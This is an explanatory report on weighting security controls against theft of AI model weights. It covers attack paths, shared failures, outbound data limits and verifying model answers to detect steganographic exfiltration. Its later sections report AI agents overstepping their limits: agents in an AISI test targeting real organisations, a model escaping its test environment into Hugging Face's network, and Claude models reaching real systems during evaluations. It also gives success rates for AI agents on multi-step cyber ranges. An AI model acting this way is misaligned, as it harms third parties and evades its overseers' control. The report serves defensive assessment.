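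Two of RAND's attack vectors exploit partial coverage by using less secure extra copies of sensitive data or less secure alternative ways to log in. A developer can meet a requirement on 95 percent of its servers and still have a bypass probability near 1 if the other 5 percent lead to the model weights. The assessor should therefore ask which systems are uncovered and what an attacker could reach from them, and give little credit for the percentage. Averaging over covered and uncovered cases is reasonable only where the attacker can't tell in advance what is covered, as with random bag searches, or lacks the time to find out.

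The best evidence of a control's partial strength is a trial, but trials are usually small. If a test team gets past a control in four of ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent, and the test team may be weaker than the attacker in question. Malacaria and Zhang go further and treat the effectiveness of controls as unobservable, so they can't check their best defence plan against real outcomes. An assessor without trial results should at least calculate the score with a low and a high value, as in the table above.

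### Why RAND's feasibility scores don't multiply

RAND's scores are already probabilities, so it would be convenient to multiply the scores of the vectors along a path.

Multiplying the scores would give a meaningless result, partly because they assume an SL1 victim. A developer that fixed all its gaps would therefore get the same product as before.

The scores also overlap. A vector can count as successful even if it is only one part of a chain, and RAND's estimate includes the attacker's ability to carry out any other attacks the vector requires first. Suppose two consecutive steps each score 3, which means a 40 to 60 percent chance of success. Multiplying the two gives 16 to 36 percent. But if the expert who scored the second step already allowed for the difficulty of the first, the chance of completing both is still 40 to 60 percent, and multiplying counts the first step twice.

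The product could instead be higher than any single attacker's true chance, because each score describes the class's best attacker for that vector.

RAND doesn't suggest using its vector scores this way. It lists "the ability to creatively string these attack vectors together" among the things the scores miss, and puts explicit analysis of that ability outside the scope of that chapter. Combinations affect its security levels only through the recommendations of the experts it consulted. The scores are still useful for deciding which paths to draw for a given class of attacker. Each probability along those paths has to be based on the developer's own controls and conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps.

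### Controls that fail together

Multiplication also assumes that controls fail independently. A second lock adds a lot of protection if a thief has to pick both, but hardly any if both keys hang on the same hook. A *common-cause failure* is a single event that disables several controls at once.

In the example, restricted access to the model weights (C2) and the outbound data limit (C3) are separate controls, but the same administrator might be able to change the settings of both. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an attacker takes over that administrator's account, which disables both controls, and that everything else stays the same:

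- With C2 and C3 disabled, the chance of theft is 1 − (1 − 0.488) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.508.
- Otherwise it is 0.089, as before.
- Overall, it is 0.1 × 0.508 + 0.9 × 0.089 = 0.131.

One shared account raises the chance of theft by almost half, even though every control on the checklist is complete. It raises each control's bypass probability from 0.2 to 0.28. An assessor who accounted only for that change, and still treated the two controls as independent, would put the chance of theft at 0.115 and miss part of the increase.

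The damage depends on which controls share a weakness. If a single event with a 10 percent chance of happening disabled both guarding and encryption, it would open the physical path completely, and the chance of theft would be 0.181. A data-centre manager who directs the guards and holds the encryption keys would create this kind of shared weakness.

Common causes rarely appear on a list of controls, because each line describes one safeguard, not what it relies on. RAND's category of attacks on the access control system itself is a good place to start looking for them. It covers flaws and deliberate backdoors in the software that checks identities, and theft of the secrets that software depends on. Most digital controls rely on such a system to identify someone before deciding what to allow. The assessor can check the controls on each path for any account, supplier, software or person that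 could defeat two of them. The assessor will have to guess the probability of a common cause, but leaving it out treats that probability as zero.

### The 2023 Exchange Online intrusion

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major breaches, described a theft of this kind in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Hackers linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including senior US officials. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

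The intruders had a signing key, a secret that Microsoft used to vouch for people logging in to consumer accounts. With it, they could forge proof of identity. Several failures had to coincide for the key to be so valuable:

- Somebody stole it. The Board could not establish how, and neither could Microsoft.
- It still worked. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after a replacement contributed to an outage. It had no automatic system to replace them or to warn that one was too old.
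- Business email accepted it. A flaw in checking identities let a key meant for consumer accounts open the accounts of organisations.

The attack needed all of these failures (an AND), so retiring the old key or checking its scope correctly would have stopped it even after the theft. A checklist might have recorded each failure as a modest partial gap in key management or software quality, and a weighted sum would have taken off a few points for each. The key was also a common cause, since every mailbox that accepted it became vulnerable at once.

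The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule to flag unusual mailbox access. By then the intruders had been reading some accounts for at least six weeks.

The target was email, and terabytes of model weights would have been harder to remove. But a stolen secret, a lapsed control and a flawed check could occur together at any large developer.

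Routine reviews can miss these combinations. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one in its own staging cloud, using an AI model at a cost of under £150. By combining five independent steps, an ordinary user could have reached other users' work and data. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review was unlikely to find it.

### Detection along the path

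Longer chains do give defenders more chances to notice. If each step has probability d of raising an alert, and someone acts on an alert in time with probability a, an attacker completes n steps undisturbed with this probability:

(1 − d × a)ⁿ

With a 10 percent chance of an alert at each step, the results are:

| Alerts that someone acts on in time | 3 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 4% |
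| Half | 86% | 21% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

An intruder on the remote path meets three controls in the example but may need dozens of steps to get from one to the next, and any of those steps could show up in a log.

The last row matters most for scoring, because a developer that collects logs but never reads them would probably get half credit for a detection control that does nothing to reduce the chance of theft. The formula also assumes that each alert is an independent chance to catch the attacker. If all alerts go through one logging system, an attacker who disables it can complete the remaining steps without setting off an alert, which is another common-cause failure.

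Scores should also account for how long a developer takes to notice an intruder. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools. Some of the agents went beyond the test and targeted real people and organisations, though their attempts failed. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that the institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The incident report, which Willison (2026) quotes, dates the start of the activity to 25 July. An hour is a good response time, but a developer that takes three days to notice an intruder should get little credit for detection on any path that an attacker can complete in one day.

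### AI agents and long attack chains

Assessors have had two reasons to worry less about long paths. The probabilities of completing each step multiply, so the whole path is less likely to succeed, and each step takes skilled people time, so an attacker may give up or choose another target. The results of 2026 have weakened both reasons.

AISI measures agents on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that an agent has to break into from start to finish. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven AI models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges, one requiring a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used per attempt produced roughly the same further progress, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. By May, Anthropic's Claude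 Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Those ranges had weak defences and a route that the designers had planted. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

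| AI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with $1,000, could pay for five attempts at the median cost. However, AISI ran its tests with OpenAI's public safeguards against hacking switched off, so that amateur could not buy the same thing today. A state or criminal group that stole an AI model, or trained its own, would not face those safeguards.

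Other conditions also favoured the agents. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. AISI noted that its earlier ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

A larger set of tests allows a rough check on multiplying the success rates of individual steps. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 1,148 small networks in which an agent has to compromise three machines in order, each reachable only from the one before. They gave four AI models one attempt of up to an hour at each network. If the steps were independent and equally hard, the success rate for compromising all three machines would be the cube of the rate for compromising the first.

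| AI model | First machine | All three, if independent | All three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 74% | 40% | 56% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44% | 9% | 24% |

Every model compromised all three machines more often than an assessor would have predicted by cubing its success rate on the first. For GPT-5.6-Luna, that prediction would have been less than half the actual rate. Among Kimi-K3's runs that compromised the second machine, 87 percent went on to compromise the third. The gap between predicted and actual rates is probably due in part to Jiang and colleagues counting refusals and early stops as failures, since runs that stopped immediately lowered the first-machine success rate. Later machines may also have been easier.

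Longer paths still stop some attacks, since between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that got into the first machine never finished. The agents in the table also knew which services to attack and which published flaws those services had. When Kimi-K3 was given only an entry address and a goal, its success rate fell from 56 to 15 percent. A larger network around the same path had less effect, lowering its success rate from 61 to 50 percent, though it took 70 percent more actions. At least against these four agents, hiding the route seems to protect more than adding machines around it.

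The evidence on whether AI models can breach well-defended targets is mixed. OpenAI's most serious grade for hacking ability, "Critical", covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this grade, and that AISI thinks its own results support the same view of both Astra models. Irregular tested the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. But the model's average success rate on long, multi-stage operations was 59 percent, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

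Irregular's results for evasion (avoiding detection) barely moved, at 52 percent against 51. If that pattern holds, a long path now deters attackers mainly because they might be caught, and much less because of the work involved. Active defence seems to help. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that an automated defender that closed ports and changed rules during the attack cut AI attackers' success to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the set-up. Alias Robotics is a security vendor describing its own research, and the range is too wide to supply a bypass probability.

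Agents have also completed chains outside test ranges. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, reports that in July 2026 an AI model discovered new software flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the production network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI also helps more ordinary attackers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI tools have made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, without giving them new kinds of weakness to exploit. A persistent attacker can build a chain from small, familiar gaps.

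For scoring, this means raising the bypass probabilities of digital controls, most of all for those that worked by making attacks tedious. Suppose agents increase the bypass probability of complete login security (C1) and complete access restrictions (C2) from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance that remote intrusion is open rises from 0.008 to 0.05. This makes remote intrusion more likely to be open than either of the two short paths, which stay at 0.04, and raises the total chance of theft from 0.089 to 0.124. The figures for physical removal need not change, because an agent can't carry a drive past a guard.

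Three partial controls scored 0.5 each leave a path open with probability 0.125, and an attacker who makes ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 0.74. The second figure holds only if chance decides each attempt separately, as when a guard is sometimes inattentive. If 0.5 instead expresses the assessor's doubt about whether a control has a flaw, repeating the attack on a sound control achieves nothing. Most real controls are somewhere between the two. An assessor should say which meaning a probability has, since the difference is large when attacks are easy to repeat.

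### Remedies for the weighted sum

An assessor can correct for combinations in at least four ways, which differ in how much data they need. The table's 10-point penalty and 60 percent cap are arbitrary.

| Remedy | Developer X | Developer Y | What the assessor has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-level score (weakest path) | 0.25 | 0.10 | The paths and a bypass probability for each control |
| Penalty for two gaps on one path | 80% | 90% | The pairs of controls that share a path and a penalty for each |
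| Cap if a path has no complete control | 60% | 90% | The paths and a rating of complete, partial or absent |
| Full recalculation | 0.289 | 0.196 | The paths, the bypass probabilities and any common causes |

*Path-level scores* multiply the bypass probabilities along each path. They are easy to explain because a developer can see which path is weak and which controls are on it. Reporting only the weakest path hides how many others are nearly as bad. If four separate paths each score 0.10, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one is open, but the weakest-path score is 0.10, the same as for a single path. A table of all the paths solves this when there are few of them. The seven scenarios that Malacaria and Zhang drew up from documented attacks each have between one and 44 paths, and few readers would work through 44.

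*Pair penalties* keep the familiar percentage score. Only seven of the 21 pairs in the example share a path, so the list is short, but with 50 controls there would be 1,225 pairs to check. They also miss larger combinations. If C1, C2 and C3 are all partial, their separate effects sum to an added risk of 0.098. Exact corrections for the three pairs raise this to 0.145, but the true figure is 0.162.

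A *cap* needs no probabilities, which makes it the most practical choice when the evidence is thin. But it treats a "complete" control as a guarantee, so it can penalize the path that is less likely to be open. Three partial controls on the remote path leave it open with probability 0.125 and trigger the cap, while a supplier path with no supplier checks and a complete outbound data limit is open with probability 0.2 and does not trigger it. With a cap, upgrading one control can also raise the score by 30 points, while further work adds much less.

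*Full recalculation* is the only one of the four that handles shared controls, common causes and alternative paths together, and it can also include detection. Matthews and colleagues show how to update the probabilities in an attack graph after an alert by discarding the simulated attacks that conflict with the evidence and counting successes among the rest. When the evidence is rare, this discards most of the simulations. They found it more efficient in most cases to fix the observed facts in every simulation and weight each result by how probable those facts were. The same model can estimate where an intruder has been and is likely to go next. But a developer can't check the result by eye, and a figure like 0.289 looks exact even though it depends on a good deal of guesswork about partial controls.

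If the assessor can defend rough bypass probabilities, a table of path-level scores is probably the best compromise, with full recalculation as a check for common causes. Otherwise, a weighted sum with a cap is more honest than a score based on invented probabilities. Either is better than the plain sum for deciding what to fix. Completing one of Developer X's two partial controls halves its chance of theft, from 0.289 to 0.146. Completing one of Developer Y's lowers its chance of theft by only about a quarter, yet each fix adds five points to the plain sum.

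## Limits on outbound data as a heavily weighted control

The outbound data limit (C3) has the largest control weight in the seven-control example, because every theft over the network ends with someone sending a very large file out of the data centre. The limit slows down that last step:

time to copy = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

Two terabytes take about 23 days to send out at one megabyte a second, and over six years at ten kilobytes a second. A limit on outbound data therefore delays even an intruder who has already got past the staff login and the access restrictions. RAND assumes that frontier models will keep growing, which would lengthen the delay.

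The limit protects only large secrets. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the design the weights fit into, contains much less information than the weights, and that an engineer could take it out by memorizing it.

### How low the limit has to be

If copying takes years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all of it, so the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. If copying takes weeks, someone has to notice and stop it. With a fixed chance p of that happening each day, the thief finishes a copy that takes T days with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. For a two-terabyte file, this gives:

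| Permitted rate | Time to copy | Thief finishes, if p is 1% | Thief finishes, if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 98% | 89% |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 79% | 31% |
| 100 kB/s | 231 days | 10% | under 0.01% |
| 10 kB/s | 6.3 years | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The last two columns are estimates of C3's bypass probability, which was set at 0.2 in the example for a complete control. With a limit of 1 MB/s and a 1 percent daily chance of catching the thief, the estimate is 0.79. That raises the chance of theft in the example from 0.089 to 0.236, although the limit would still count as present on a checklist.

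The intruders in the 2023 Exchange Online case had been reading some accounts for at least six weeks before anyone noticed, so a 1 percent daily chance of detection may not be too pessimistic. In six weeks, a thief limited to 1 MB/s could copy 3.6 terabytes.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression can shorten the copying time. An assessor should therefore leave a wide margin and not rely on the size of the file on disk.

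### The SL5 draft's physical limit

RAND introduces a hardware-enforced limit on output at SL4. Thiergart and colleagues make such a limit central to their SL5 draft, which keeps the most sensitive model weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Under entry SC-7(10) of the NIST catalogue, they require hardware to enforce a physical limit on the data leaving each enclave, so that the limit prevents theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected".

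The draft gives no figure for the limit. Developers are to set it based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft is "infeasible within acceptable time scales". Thiergart and colleagues list the specific thresholds among their open questions. Two developers could therefore both claim to meet SC-7(10) even if one's limit were a hundred times the other's. An assessor should record the limit and how long copying the weights would take at that rate, because marking the control as met shows neither.

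The requirement assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues say the developer needs other controls where that is false. To keep the outputs small, they suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and sending summaries of results to those that remain outside. The enclave can also remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

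A low limit on outbound data hinders research. Each enclave has to fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Training one model across several sites could be infeasible under these rules, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for ideas on how to do it.

### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits the company has placed on data leaving the environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block the traffic if bandwidth use looks unusual. Anthropic considers these limits more experimental than its other new controls, many of which follow established practice elsewhere.

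This version depends on detection more than the SL5 draft's does. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker who has compromised much of the rest of the company's systems would find it very difficult to steal model weights before anyone notices. It also reports that setting the limits improved detection and response, because staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems.

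Anthropic has reported several developments in 2026:

- In February, Anthropic put the limits first in a list of ten notable controls on model weights. It said the ten were meant to stop most non-state attackers. State attackers with new kinds of attack, and insiders with access to the systems that process model weights, were out of scope.
- In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. This complements a rate limit, because it reduces the number of routes that need one.
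- The limits were still among the ten controls in Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.
- In October, Anthropic said it had built prototype isolated environments to find out how much they would slow down its work, and planned to run inference systems (which generate a model's answers) in such environments soon. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

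None of these accounts gives the permitted rate, which is understandable, since an attacker could use it for planning. But without the rate, an outside assessor can't calculate how long it would take to copy the weights, and can conclude little more than that the control exists. To give the control a low bypass probability against OC4, the assessor would need to see the rate in confidence.

Anthropic's isolated prototypes mainly address theft over the network. The company says it focused on other work rather than on giving them comparable physical security, though it has added data-centre physical security to its goals.

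### Ways round the limit

The calculation assumes that the limit covers the combined data going out of all servers. A limit on each server isn't enough. If 10,000 servers may each send 10 kB/s, together they can send 100 MB/s, which is enough to send two terabytes in less than six hours.

An outbound data limit provides only partial coverage if some systems, such as a backup system, have permission to exceed it. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the improvements it still had to make to its controls. New data centres may also lack the limit when the first copy of the model weights arrives.

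The SL5 draft allows one exception to the outbound limit. Transfers too large for the limit must go by encrypted physical media, with appropriate safeguards. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of distributed training in which sites exchange training updates this way every day. This keeps the data off the network, but thieves could steal the drives in transit.

The seven-control example can include this path. Suppose the developer begins sending encrypted copies of the model weights between sites, and adds an eighth control, secure transport, with the usual bypass probability of 0.2. A thief can now get a drive either by beating the guards (C6) or by beating the secure transport (C8), and in both cases has to defeat the encryption (C7):

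Physical theft = b7 AND (b6 OR b8)

The chance of physical theft rises from 0.04 to 0.2 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.072, and the total chance of theft rises from 0.089 to 0.120. Encryption's weight rises from 21 to 30 percent of the score and overtakes that of the outbound limit, which falls from 27 to 21 percent. An assessor who kept the old weights would wrongly give the outbound limit the most credit.

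### Verifying a model's answers

A developer that serves the public can't set the limit very low, because it has to send answers to customers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that providers often have to let hundreds of gigabytes a day flow in and out of their data centres. At 300 gigabytes a day, all of it outbound, two terabytes would leave in under a week. An attacker who controls the servers could hide pieces of the model weights in ordinary-looking answers, a practice called steganography.

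Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the answers themselves. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates the probability of every possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the calculation and see which token should have come out. An attacker who hides data in the answer has to change some of the tokens.

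The method works as follows:

1. The inference server produces an answer as usual.
2. A separate verification server, with its own isolated hardware and software, runs the same model on the prompt and answer, using the same seed.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token.
4. It flags answers containing choices that honest variation is unlikely to explain.

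Step 3 is the difficult one because tiny rounding differences between honest servers can change which token comes out. A verifier that required an exact match would therefore raise constant false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues measured this variation and designed a separate estimate for each of the two common ways of picking tokens. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the verifier has the whole text and can process its tokens in parallel.

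Existing alternatives are either weak or slow. Filters that look for strange text take little compute, but a capable attacker can evade them. Cryptographic proofs that a server ran the right calculation offer the strongest guarantee, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for a model the size of LLaMA-2.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the traffic's capacity for stolen data, which slows the theft at least 200-fold. Copying a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. If defenders have a 1 percent chance each day of finding the attacker by other means, the attacker's chance of finishing falls from 99 percent to about 13 percent.

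Several assumptions lie behind that result:

- The attacker controls the inference server but not the verification server. An administrator with access to both would be a common cause of failure.
- The stolen data leaves in the model's answers. Other outbound traffic still needs a limit.
- The model isn't meant to reveal its own weights. If it did so as intended behaviour, the answers would pass the check.
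- Someone acts on the alarms. An attacker who ignores the risk of detection can still copy at full speed, and one with many servers might finish before anyone responds.

The false-alarm rate is also unclear. Rinberg and colleagues report it as below 1 in 100 in their summary but 1 in 10,000 in their list of results. In a million honest items, the first rate would mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second would mean 100. Staff could investigate 100, but would probably start ignoring alarms if there were 10,000. The tests also used models much smaller than the terabyte-sized ones that need protecting, so the 200-fold figure is better treated as a promising result than as an input to a score.

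In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had applied the idea in a prototype, which runs on its production inference and checks that answers come from a particular set of model weights. While developing it, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't said how much the prototype would slow a theft.

### Writing down and retesting the assumptions

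A heavily weighted control needs a written list of the assumptions behind its weight, with a date for retesting each one. A false assumption does little harm if the control carries 3 percent of the score, but it can make the whole score misleading if the control carries 27 percent.

For the fictional developer, the record for C3 might look like this:

| Assumption | What could make it false | When to retest |
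|---|---|---|
| The smallest usable copy of the model weights is two terabytes | A new or smaller model; better compression | At every model release |
| No more than 100 kB/s leaves the enclosure, apart from verified answers | A new connection; a changed setting | After every network change |
| Staff have at least a 1% chance each day of stopping a slow theft | Broken logging; staff who ignore alarms | Twice a year, in an unannounced drill |
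| No system is exempt | A temporary exception that nobody removed | Every month |
| Model weights never leave on physical media | A new site that needs a copy | Before any such transfer |

The second assumption is easy to test by trying to send out a large dummy file and timing the transfer. NIST's SC-7(10) already requires exfiltration tests, though it leaves their frequency to the organisation.

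An outbound limit has to be tested, because reading its settings does not show that it works. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration, and it now asks evaluators to verify that configuration before every evaluation. No model weights were at risk, but an outbound limit can fail in the same way.

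When a retest is overdue, the assessor can treat the control as partial until someone retests it. Treating C3 as partial raises the chance of theft in the example from 0.089 to 0.164, which gives the developer a good reason to retest on time.

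## Whether different assessors reach the same weights

If a developer changes assessors and gets a different score, it learns little about its security. Path-based weighting is vulnerable to this problem because an assessor makes dozens of judgements before calculating anything. Ordinary security assessments already have the same problem. MITRE (2024), advising FedRAMP on its metrics, lists inconsistent techniques among assessors as one obstacle to reusing someone else's assessment.

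Two assessors who examine the same developer can disagree about four things:

- *Paths:* which attack paths they draw.
- *Detail:* how finely they divide those paths.
- *Links:* which controls they attach to which steps.
- *Effectiveness:* how likely an attacker is to get past each control.

### The seven-control example in other hands

Suppose a second assessor of the fictional developer leaves out physical removal, thinking it too unlikely to matter. They also put restricted access (C2) on the supplier path, reasoning that a tampered component would have to use the same interface that everyone else uses. A third assessor keeps the original paths but splits remote intrusion into three variants, according to how the intruder first gets in. C1, C2 and C3 are on all three variants.

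The table gives the resulting control weights for C2 and guarding (C6) under path counting and risk change. Encrypted storage (C7) has the same weight as guarding in every row.

| Model | C2, path counting | C6, path counting | C2, risk change | C6, risk change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| C2 also on the supplier path | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Physical removal left out | 0.25 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
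| Both changes (second assessor) | 0.33 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Remote intrusion split in three (third assessor) | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

Under path counting, a developer with no guards and no encryption scores 80 percent with the original model and 100 percent with the second assessor's. Both assessors' arithmetic is correct, and a reader who saw only the two scores couldn't tell where the assessors disagreed.

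The more exact rule, risk change, makes this disagreement larger. Under it, the second assessor's two decisions multiply the weight of C2 by about six, compared with less than two under path counting. Risk change makes more use of the layout of the paths, so a difference in layout can change the weights more.

The risk calculation does help with the third assessor. Under path counting, the needless split nearly doubles the weight of staff login security, from 0.10 to 0.19. The risk calculation leaves the weights unchanged, as long as whatever defeats a control in one variant would also defeat it in the other two. If the login system (C1) could instead fail separately in each variant, the chance of theft would rise from 0.089 to 0.097. The split would then reflect a factual claim about the login system that can be checked.

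Disagreement about one control's effectiveness can change the weights of other controls. If one assessor gives guarding a bypass probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.5, the first gives encryption a weight of 0.21 and the second gives it 0.41, even if they agree about encryption itself. These weights use normalised Birnbaum importance, since the bypass probabilities now differ.

### How much people differ in the threats they find

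The most useful evidence comes from related tasks, such as threat modelling for ordinary software. It suggests that people differ much more in which threats they find than in how they rate threats someone else has described.

*A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) reports an experiment in which 45 master's students, working in 22 teams, listed the security threats to a home monitoring system from the same documents. The teams used STRIDE, a Microsoft method built around six categories of threat, such as spoofing and tampering. Twelve teams examined the system one component at a time, and ten examined the interactions between components. The researchers then marked every threat the teams listed against their own list.

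Each team listed between 0 and 10 correct threats and between 1 and 63 incorrect ones. In total, the teams listed 123 correct threats and 230 incorrect ones. Some teams had high error counts because they named threat categories without describing an attack, which counted as incorrect under the marking scheme.

The choice between the two variants made little difference. Teams that went by interaction found an average of 3.57 correct threats an hour, against 2.50 for teams that went by component. In the original experiment, with 110 students, teams that went by interaction found fewer (3.27 against 4.35). Neither difference was statistically significant, so the replication doesn't overturn the original result, but it also couldn't establish that the variants are equivalent. Results varied far more among teams using the same variant than between the two averages, so telling everyone to follow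 one method would probably leave most of the variation.

The students had about two hours and most had no security background, so they are a poor substitute for professional assessors. The original experiment gave larger teams about four hours, and those teams found more than twice as many correct threats on average. That is some reason to give path drawing to a group with plenty of time, but the experiments differed in both team size and time, so it isn't clear which mattered.

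Part of the difficulty is knowing when to stop. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, point out that threat analysis has no definition of done and no guarantee of completeness, so practitioners keep rechecking their material for anything they missed. Attack trees can also be incomplete. Konsta and colleagues call drawing them by hand error-prone and non-exhaustive, and cite an earlier survey that found no standard way to represent attack models.

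### One study of both finding and rating

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) studied a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents make payments for their users. They compiled 48 threats to it, then tested separately whether another method would find the same threats and whether other people would rate them the same way.

For the first test, Aviv and colleagues used STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They ran it once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol. The 124 threats it produced covered 32 of the 48 in the catalogue, 19 fully and 13 partly. Two outside annotators reviewed the other 16 and in the end judged them all valid and distinct, so this second method had missed a third of the catalogue. It also added nothing to the catalogue, which makes the original look fairly thorough, although Aviv and colleagues had described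 the system to the tool in the same terms they used themselves.

For the second test, eight raters from universities and industry scored 25 of the threats. After two practice cases, each rater scored five threats that everyone rated and ten that half the group rated, for a total of 120 ratings. They filled in 21 items for each threat, and the researchers used these to calculate a severity band such as "medium" or "high". Eleven of the items came from CVSS, the standard scoring system for software flaws, and the other ten covered features of AI agents, such as how far the agent acts on its own.

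The resulting band matched the one from the original rater in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5 percent. The researchers also calculated agreement among the eight raters:

| Measure | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Pairs of ratings in exactly the same band | 0.923 | 0.846 to 0.980 |

AC2 and alpha both correct for chance agreement and give partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring bands. Aviv and colleagues had set a target of 0.61 for the lower end of the interval. AC2 meets that target easily but alpha doesn't, so agreement is probably good but less certain than it appears from the first row.

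The result can't be carried over directly to control weights. The threats and the deployment each one applied to were fixed in advance, so the raters could not disagree about paths or detail. The bands are also wide. Scores of 4.0 and 6.9 both count as medium, so two raters can agree on the band while their scores differ by almost three points on a ten-point scale. Control weights are numbers, so they would reflect differences of that size.

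### Why raw agreement can mislead

Chance accounts for much of the agreement between security assessors, because most controls at a competent developer are in place. Suppose two assessors examine the same 50 controls and each find five gaps. If they give the same grade to 42 controls, or 84 percent, they agree on only one gap. Each found gaps in four controls that the other marked as complete.

Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, exposes this:

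kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two assessors who each assigned five gaps at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the controls. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Reporting only the 84 percent hides that the assessors disagree about nearly every gap.

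### Where experts disagree about theft of model weights

The experts in RAND's 2024 study were judging the right subject. RAND published no agreement statistic, but it describes a clear pattern:

- Opinions varied little on most ordinary computer attacks, such as stolen credentials. Access to many unknown software flaws at once was an exception.
- They varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chain attacks, human intelligence and hard-to-get access such as eavesdropping. Side channels were especially contentious.
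- On attacks specific to AI systems, most experts agreed that the feasibility was very uncertain.
- They converged more on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do than on OC4 and OC5.

The process probably made the experts look more united than they were at the start. RAND showed them its tentative scores, asked for corrections and then brought them together in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attack vectors.

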